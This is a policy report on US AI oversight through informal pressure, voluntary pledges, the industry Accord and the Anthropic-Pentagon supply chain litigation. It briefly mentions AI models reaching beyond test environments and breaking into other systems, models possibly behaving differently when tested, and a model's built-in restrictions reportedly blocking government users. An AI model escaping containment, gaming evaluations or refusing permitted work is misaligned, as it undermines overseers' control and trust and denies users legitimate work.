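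Clayton's report could help as well, if it names the agency that leads each stage of a review and the official who can restrict a model. A list of principles that Sacks and Bessent could both sign would be weaker evidence. The report might also recommend leaving more of the oversight to industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a proposal by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations that includes a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Agencies would still have to agree on who steps in when a company breaks those standards.

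After February 12, the White House could extend the SI Force, let it lapse, or give its work to a permanent office with staff and money. An extension alone would be little evidence that the group works, because a committee can meet for years without deciding anything. A lack of public quarrels would be just as hard to interpret, since members who expect to lose an argument in the group may take it straight to the president.

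## What can informal agreements and pressure achieve, and what do they cost?

The Super Intelligence Force has no legal power to order a company to do anything, so it deals with AI companies through promises and warnings. Other parts of the government have relied on the same methods under both Biden and Trump. Congress has given the executive branch few powers designed for AI, and a willing company can make a promise within days.

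### Four kinds of informal channel

Informal channels steer companies without a binding rule. Both administrations have used all four of the main kinds:

- A public pledge is an announcement of what a company will do. Seven AI companies made safety pledges at Biden's White House in July 2023. In September 2026, Trump said technology executives had agreed to do more for communities near their data centers, for example by supporting local schools, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
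- A signed voluntary agreement has a text and signatures but no legal penalty. Biden's AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and its successor, CAISI, added three more companies under Trump.
- A private request leaves the public out. Biden's officials privately urged social media companies to remove false posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Trump's officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.
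- An implied threat hints at a penalty. While Biden's officials were pressing social media companies in 2021, the White House said it was reviewing the law that protects those companies from lawsuits over users' posts. In October 2026, the SI Force told AI labs to report incidents and added, in a line that Stan quotes, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

In practice, informal agreements and pressure overlap. The White House's July 2023 announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, also promised "decisive action to keep Americans safe", an executive order and a push for legislation. A company thinking of staying out could guess that stricter rules might follow.

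The June 2026 request to OpenAI may have put pressure on the company even without a threat, because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but OpenAI had no way of knowing that. Courts decide when pressure becomes unlawful coercion, but even a lawful request can be a poor way to govern.

### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

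The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to protect their systems against hackers and disloyal employees. They also promised to publish reports on powerful new models and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments were to stay in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

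Eight more companies joined the commitments in September 2023. Biden's executive order then built on them by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues broke the eight commitments into specific actions and scored each of the 16 companies on whether public documents showed it had taken those actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The seven original companies did better than the ones that joined later. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored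 zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies did. A company might guard its weights well but say little about how, since a detailed description could help a thief. But the public can't tell such a company from one that has done nothing, which makes a public pledge much less useful.

A more visible failure came in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling it experimental, and didn't publish a safety document on it until about three weeks later. The 2023 promise to report on significant public releases set no deadline and gave nobody the job of deciding whether an "experimental" release counted.

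It is also hard to tell how much the pledges changed. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to probe GPT-4 and published a report on its risks in March 2023, four months before it made any promise to the White House. The pledges may have mattered more for companies that were doing less. The evidence suggests that pledges can spread the better companies' existing habits, but are weak at getting companies to do expensive things that outsiders can't check.

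The Trump administration criticized Biden's approach to AI and then adopted part of it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes the June 2026 testing framework as arguably a continuation of the 2023 commitments, with a new focus on cybersecurity and national security.

### Wu's case for threats

Tim Wu, a law professor who later advised Biden on technology and competition, defended informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). A threat in his sense is a warning that an agency may act if companies don't change course. It can come in a letter, a speech or a private meeting. His argument goes roughly like this:

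1. When a technology or business practice is new, an agency knows little about its effects, and the facts keep changing.
2. A formal rule written at that point may well be wrong. It also takes a long time to write and a long time to undo.
3. Doing nothing has a cost too, because companies build their businesses around the practice and it becomes harder to change.
4. A warning can change companies' behavior right away, and the agency can drop or adjust it as it learns more.
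5. So when an industry is changing fast and the facts are uncertain, a warning can be better than either a rule or silence.

Much of this fits AI unusually well, because a technical threshold can go out of date within months and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The GPT-5.6 request took effect at once, ended in about two weeks, and left no rule to repeal.

Wu's argument depends on the government learning from its warnings, and it is less clear that it does. Neither side has said what OpenAI changed in GPT-5.6 during the talks. If the officials involved kept good notes, the next review could build on them. Otherwise, the government gave up the safeguards of a formal process and learned little in return.

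Wu prefers ordinary rules to threats in a settled industry, where an agency can find out what it needs to know. He treats a threat as a useful early stage that should lead to a rule or a formal case when the uncertainty falls, so a threat that continues indefinitely loses its justification.

This limit is helpful because some questions about AI are more uncertain than others. Nobody knows where next year's threshold for dangerous hacking skills should be, so an informal approach makes sense there. But there is little doubt that a lab should promptly tell the government when its model has broken into somebody else's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. By Wu's reasoning, incident reporting is ready for a rule, though the hacking threshold may not be.

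A threat also has to be believable. Hours before he announced the Accord, Trump promised that the government wouldn't support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI, according to Rugaber and colleagues. That made companies less likely to fear new legislation if they broke their promises. But the June export controls had shown that officials might act suddenly against a single company. Companies therefore had good reason to fear an unexpected call from an official but little reason to fear a general law, which would be easier to plan around.

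The legal scholar Lars Noah raised a different objection in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). He worried about agencies using a power they have to obtain something they couldn't lawfully demand. A company that needs a permit will agree to a lot to get it. Anthropic's promises in June look like an example, or at least a similar case. The company agreed to work with the government on releases of future models, which no statute clearly required, while the Commerce Department was keeping Anthropic's current models offline.

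The agencies Wu describes also usually have a statute, a field of expertise and the option of writing a rule later. In June, the warnings came from the White House and several departments at once, and none of them had general power to regulate frontier models. Export controls were available, but they were designed for foreign buyers. Because their powers fit the problem so poorly, officials had few options between making a polite request and shutting a model off.

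### What happened when the government governed by deal in 2008

Steven Davidoff and David Zaring's *Regulation by Deal* (2009) describes how the Treasury and the Federal Reserve handled failing financial firms during the 2008 crisis by negotiating with them one at a time, much as investment bankers would.

In March 2008, US officials helped JPMorgan Chase buy the investment bank Bear Stearns over a weekend, with the Federal Reserve financing about $30 billion of Bear's assets. In September, they refused to finance a similar rescue of Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt. The next day, the Federal Reserve offered the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80% of the company.

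In Davidoff and Zaring's account, the officials generally stayed within the wording of their powers, although they stretched it. They chose deals partly because the law gave them no good way to wind up an investment bank. Deals were also fast, but each one dealt with a single firm's emergency, so together they didn't amount to a policy. After the Bear Stearns rescue, for example, investors could reasonably have expected one for Lehman.

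Haste also caused mistakes. JPMorgan's first agreement with Bear contained a badly drafted guarantee that might have left JPMorgan responsible for Bear's trades even if Bear's shareholders voted against the sale. The companies had to renegotiate within days, and the price rose from $2 a share to $10.

This is fairly similar to what happened in June 2026, when the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently over models with similar abilities. It may have had good reasons, but a third company couldn't tell which of those reasons would count in its own case.

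Some emergencies leave too little time for formal procedures, which favors dealmaking. In 2008, officials sometimes had only until markets opened in Asia on Monday morning, which left no time for a public comment period. Some AI emergencies may be just as short. But the 2008 deals also gave Congress time to legislate. It approved a rescue fund within weeks of Lehman's collapse, and in 2010 it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created a legal process for winding up large failing financial firms. Six months after the Anthropic order, Congress had passed no equivalent law for dangerous models.

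### The Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the administration's main attempt to replace case-by-case deals with something more general. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought of it at a state dinner for China's president in September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch on September 29 and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Administration officials reportedly also helped shape the text.

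The document runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Run internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
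2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The overall design is sensible on paper, because bad news can reach the board in several ways and doesn't depend on one executive passing it on. But some of it repeats the 2023 commitments, which already promised testing by outside experts and which five of the six signers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had also joined. The board committee is new, but none of the four commitments requires a company to publish anything, whereas the 2023 text promised public reports.

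The sixth signer was Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. More than 30 people sat around the table, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. This leaves a large gap in the deal, because both companies develop their own models and have invested heavily in other AI companies. It doesn't show that they object to safety controls, since both made the 2023 commitments.

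The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies and the SI Force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the audit covers and when it ends |
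| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline can be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How demanding the minimum is |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

The White House went from a text without dates to this list in about nine weeks, which is very quick by the standards of federal rulemaking. Both deadlines also fall before the SI Force's 120 days end on February 12, so it can see which companies met them before it finishes its recommendations. But the White House set no penalty for missing a date, and a company that hires an auditor on December 31 will have met the deadline even if the results don't arrive until 2029.

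Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the larger gap is that the Accord doesn't define an auditor. The Accord doesn't cover qualifications or conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise by hiring specialists to attack its models for months, while another could keep it by paying a consultant to review the paperwork for controls that the same consultant designed. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from stricter requirements, but the history of financial auditing supports her argument. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress limited what auditors could sell to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

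The signers were restrained about the Accord. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start", and Musk said the executives had more or less agreed to "grading each other's homework". Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP, asked who would punish a company for breaking it, but he also thought companies can't simply ignore such codes while demands for regulation are growing. The Accord says it may "over time" make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress does that, Wu could fairly cite the Accord as an example of his theory working.

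### Do audits bring securities law to bear?

Curi reported that Scott Kupor thinks securities law lets audits and board reports rival traditional oversight, which would answer Barbry's question. Federal securities law punishes companies that mislead investors. State corporate law is also relevant because it lets shareholders sue directors who fail to oversee the company.

Suppose an outside auditor tells a company's board that its model's safeguards fail one time in five, while the company is telling investors that the safeguards are extremely reliable. The executives could no longer say they hadn't known, so they would have to correct the statement or risk a fraud case. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law*, a law firm's analysis of the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable, explains that liability arises from the gap between what a company knows about its security and what it says in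 public.

The analysis draws on the case of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had compromised. In 2024, a federal court allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pursue fraud claims over a specific statement about the company's security practices. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

The best precedent for Kupor on directors' duties is a shareholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. The company sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died in 2015. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 2019 because the board apparently had no system for hearing about food safety. An AI company whose board committee gets regular safety reports would have such a system. Its directors would find it harder to claim ignorance, but the committee would also help to protect them. Delaware courts generally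 hold directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, and a working committee is evidence that they tried to oversee the company. Delaware's rules also don't govern SpaceX, which moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

So Kupor is right that an audit can change a company's legal position. But the law punishes lying about the audit much more readily than skipping it. A company that missed the December deadline and said so would probably not have misled anyone. The Accord's language is little help to an investor, because courts often treat phrases like "robust internal controls" as too vague to sue over. A careful lawyer might also advise the company to keep the audit narrow and say less about safety in public, which is the opposite of what the administration wants.

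Enforcement also depends partly on the president, who chooses the SEC's commissioners. Private investors can sue, but they usually need the share price to have fallen, and the case can take years. Securities law therefore works mainly after something has gone wrong, and only for people who owned the shares. Officials cannot use it to stop an imminent dangerous launch, so it is much weaker than traditional oversight.

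### A promise without a text

The Accord is short and vague, but people can read it. The United States and China reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026 that doesn't seem to have a public text. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

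Other accounts of the meeting differ. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase covers AI in general, whereas Bessent's covers military decisions. Even Bessent's wording could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that an officer switches on a missile defense system that then chooses its targets. An American commander couldn't write a procedure from it, and neither country could show that the other had broken it.

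An unwritten understanding can still be useful. Leaders may say things in private that their militaries would never let them sign, and a first conversation can lead to a written agreement. Both governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, which their officials could use to continue the talks. But within days Trump was playing the agreement down, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." A Chinese official who read this would probably want the promise on human control in writing.

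In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise wasn't binding either, and nobody could verify it, but the White House put it in the written summary of the meeting, so Trump's officials could read the exact words two months later. By contrast, unless officials kept private notes in Shenzhen, whoever becomes president in January 2029 will have to rely on news reports of what the Treasury secretary said.

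### Speed and cooperation against the costs

The case for informal channels is strongest in an emergency. The government can reach a company within hours, and a willing company can show officials an unreleased model that no general law requires it to hand over. The companies also seem to prefer this approach, and a mandatory system might have spent its first year in court. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, but their praise is weak evidence of their preference because the administration asked for little in it and criticizing the president carries risks.

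Missing records are the easiest of these problems to avoid. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish the testing framework. The framework already exists in writing, and a voluntary process can be as public as any other, so informality doesn't explain the secrecy. Officials could also have put the GPT-5.6 request in a one-page letter with a reason and an end date, which might have taken an afternoon. Without such letters, the government can't easily check whether its own requests made anyone safer.

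Unequal access is harder to fix, since informal government depends on personal connections. Zuckerberg could shape national policy because of where he sat at a dinner. He may have used that access well, and a text that the largest companies support is more likely to succeed than one they resent. But a small AI company, a hospital or a rival without an invitation had no comparable opportunity to object. The framework can extend this advantage to the market. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, so favored companies could get better tools before their competitors.

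The same firm observes that voluntary schemes tend to become an expected standard once most of an industry joins, and that companies that stay out may face pressure or lose their reputation. This partly answers the complaint about weak enforcement. Customers might, for example, start to demand an audit in their contracts, which are enforceable. But this takes time and requires a clear standard. At the moment, two companies can both claim to have followed the Accord after doing very different things.

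Uncertainty may be the biggest drawback of informal agreements and pressure for companies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, written during the June dispute, describes them navigating "personalities and broader politics as much as policy". Companies can at least budget for a written rule, even a burdensome one. When the rule depends on personal conflicts in Washington, they have reason to spend money on lobbyists that might otherwise have gone to safety engineers.

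Officials can reasonably handle the first case of a new kind informally. The advantages of informality shrink when the same question comes up again, because officials have had time to write down an answer. By December 2026, reviews before launch were becoming routine.

Competition is the strongest limit on what voluntary promises can achieve. Companies sometimes hold back when nobody forces them, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord. But a competitor can use the delay to win customers. The pressure to launch anyway grows with the value of the model, so a promise without a penalty is least reliable when breaking it would be most profitable.

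## What protects a company that refuses the government?

The government's model reviews and incident reports depend on companies volunteering bad news about their products. In July, the Congressional Research Service noted that a company joining the reviews may face more probing questions about its training data and the results of its own attack tests. Most companies could accept such questions if officials used the answers only to deal with any dangers they revealed, but a sensible lawyer would advise a company to volunteer less if officials might also use the answers in an unrelated dispute.

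A refusal can also be a safety warning, as when a developer won't sell its model for some purpose because the model isn't reliable enough. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began partly with such a warning.

### From a contract clause to a government-wide ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing a wider rollout of Claude on a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law hadn't anticipated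 what AI could do with surveillance data.

Both restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

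Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth followed with a post forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

Days later, on March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

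Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because one of the statutes sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the other statute. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation it was reviewing, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and kept it (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*,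 2026).

On August 27, Lin issued her final ruling that the measures were unlawful. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the statute at issue in the D.C. Circuit still keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

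### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin's case concerned a procurement law that Congress wrote for the Pentagon after worries in 2010 about attacks on its computer systems. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is worded more broadly.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
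| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes, for criticizing the government in public | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic got no hearing beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

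Anthropic argued that both laws target saboteurs, and that an American company stating its terms openly is not one. The government replied that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, and the D.C. Circuit's majority agreed. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something. By that definition, a company manipulates its model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks.

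Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, and she warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different threat.

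The majority has a reasonable textual argument, since Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. But "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. The broad reading might also cover ordinary license terms, such as a mapping company's ban on using its software to guide missiles.

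The courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. They disagreed partly because Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott as well as a designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to exclude a supplier and gave the military more deference.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin also read the facts differently. The appeals court wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users more than once. Lin discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

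### The government's case

The government has a better case than the posts of February 27 suggest. Nobody is entitled to a Pentagon contract, and Lin herself wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Elected leaders answer for military decisions, so they have good reason to reject a tool that might refuse an order. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in one meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to the company's limits. If he is right, the arrangement would be unworkable in combat.

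Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the court the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude. Other contractors could still use Claude in products they sell to the military, unless the Pentagon's contracts with them prohibited it.

A developer's control over an important model can also be a real security concern. The developer shapes the model's values during training, and nobody can fully inspect the result. The government's lawyers worried that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behavior before delivering it. Undisputed evidence in Lin's case showed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version. But tests can miss hidden behavior, especially if a model detects that it is being tested.

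The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which is an argument for testing every supplier strictly. So it singled out Anthropic because it didn't trust the company, and much of its evidence that Anthropic was untrustworthy was the company's behavior in the press. A saboteur would be unlikely to announce its objections in a contract negotiation. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos.

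The government therefore had a good case for changing suppliers, a weaker one for the supply chain risk designation, and hardly any for the boycott. Its lawyers later backed away from the boycott, telling Lin that the designation before her wouldn't stop Pentagon contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

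### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

The main recent precedent on informal threats is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's top financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the NRA, the largest US gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also privately offered the insurance market Lloyd's of London leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

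In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a New York financial regulator violated the First Amendment if, as the NRA alleged, she coerced insurers into cutting ties with the group to punish its gun advocacy. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they can't threaten to use government power to punish or suppress its speech. To decide whether an official made such a threat, courts look at her words and tone, her power over the business, whether she mentioned consequences, and whether the business took her words as a threat.

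Hegseth's boycott looks similar to the conduct in *Vullo*, because it also pressed other businesses to cut off a critic. Lin cited the case when she rejected the government's position that a contract dispute involves no protected speech.

*Vullo* protects a lab less when officials ask it to delay a model. In June, for example, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because of the model's hacking ability, so OpenAI would have had trouble showing that the request punished it for its opinions. Courts also haven't settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

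It can also be hard to prove that government pressure caused the harm. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. The states and users who sued couldn't show that particular requests from officials had caused the companies to remove their posts. A company that received a request directly could offer more evidence, but it may be reluctant to sue officials it has to work with on its next launch.

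Anthropic had unusually good evidence of the government's motive. Trump and Hegseth announced the company's punishment in online posts that complained about its ideology and "arrogance", and Lin relied heavily on these posts to establish why they had acted. If they had made the same threats by phone, she would have had much less evidence. An administration that makes its threats privately is therefore harder to challenge, even when its reasons are just as bad.

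### The duty to give reasons

Companies have broader protection under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Anyone harmed by an agency's final decision can usually sue under the act, and a court can overturn the decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", though this test doesn't allow a court to do so merely because it disagrees with the agency. Lin listed some ways an agency can fail the test: relying on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignoring an important part of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

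Hegseth's designation failed. The law required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the Pentagon included nothing in its record about which alternatives it had considered.

The act has large gaps. The president doesn't count as an agency, so companies can't use the act to challenge an executive order directly, although they can challenge what agencies do to carry it out. Military and foreign affairs decisions are exempt from the comment process, but judges can still review many of them. In 2021, a federal judge used the act to block the Pentagon's designation of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a military company, about two months after the Pentagon made it.

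Export controls are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from public comment and from the usual court review for arbitrariness. These exemptions are partly justified. If the Commerce Department's export office, BIS, had to announce a chip ban months ahead, foreign buyers would stock up. Explaining a decision might also expose intelligence sources.

BIS can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, as it did to the chip maker Nvidia in 2022 under Biden. But the exemption doesn't require secrecy. In January 2025, Biden's officials published the text of their licensing scheme for chips and closed AI models, explained it, and asked for comments.

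The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline had no public text or explanation. Because of the exemption, Anthropic couldn't use the ordinary route to ask a judge whether a weakness shared by other models justified restricting these two. It could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution, but it negotiated instead. The Brennan Center reported suspicions that the Pentagon feud had played a part, which the administration's allies denied. To win in court, Anthropic would have needed evidence of the officials' motives, and this time they hadn't posted any.

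### What a lawsuit can do in time

By legal standards, Anthropic's case against the Pentagon moved quickly. Lin issued her first order in 17 days and her final ruling in 171, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days. During those 200 days, Anthropic announced Mythos and released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

The export order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's delay lasted about two weeks. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the export order and a judge had acted as fast as Lin did, the company would have regained about one day of sales. A court can later rule that a restriction was unlawful, but by then competitors may have released newer models. Accepting a deal is therefore sensible even for a company that expects to win in court.

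Litigation is more useful against penalties that officials intend to last. Lin's first order stopped the boycott before it took full effect, which probably protected Anthropic from the worst of the damage. The company had estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic still suffered some harm, as more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

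Protection is also uncertain for the next company that refuses. Anthropic argues in its petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). This is slightly overstated, since the secretary must still make written findings and face review. But unless the full court changes the result, a supplier that openly enforces limits on military use risks exclusion even if it acts in good faith.

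Anthropic also had protection that most companies lack, because it makes a product the government wants. In April, seven weeks after Trump's ban, Amodei was at the White House discussing cooperation on Mythos while the lawsuits continued. A small lab with an ordinary model would have little to offer and might run out of money before a court ruled.

It is hard to tell how far the dispute has discouraged other companies from speaking up. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Three leading labs have still disclosed incidents with their own models since then, but these disclosures don't show how many other warnings companies withheld.

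## Does AI policy outlast the president or official who made it?

AI policy can end when a new president takes office, when a sitting president changes his mind, or when the official who ran it leaves. All three have happened since 2023, so even a company that settles a dispute with the government has to guess how long the settlement will hold. A change of president is the easiest to prepare for, because everyone knows the date years in advance.

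### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main AI policy, on October 30, 2023. Its strictest part used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department on their largest models. This requirement applied to any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was probably more than any existing model had used. The company had to describe the training, explain how it protected the model's weights, and hand over the results of safety tests, such as tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

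In January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce was using these powers. BIS, the department's export office, ran a pilot survey of developers that year. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but it never finalized the rule. The government didn't publish the companies' answers, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything that the labs wouldn't have volunteered.

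Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, just under 15 months after Biden signed it. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The duty to report ended, and the proposed rule went no further. Much of the order's other work was already complete because it consisted largely of one-time tasks, such as writing reports or guidelines.

The Defense Production Act is still available, and the quarterly survey that Frazier and Rozenshtein proposed in 2026 is quite close to what BIS drafted two years earlier.

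### A chip rule with a week to go

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its AI "diffusion" rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule would have required licenses to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Some 18 close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have faced caps, and rivals such as China would have remained largely cut off. The rule also created a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

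Companies didn't have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025, according to a decision by GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress, and some provisions gave them until January 2026. The Biden administration therefore left all enforcement to its successor. Two days before the May deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes the bureau calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one.

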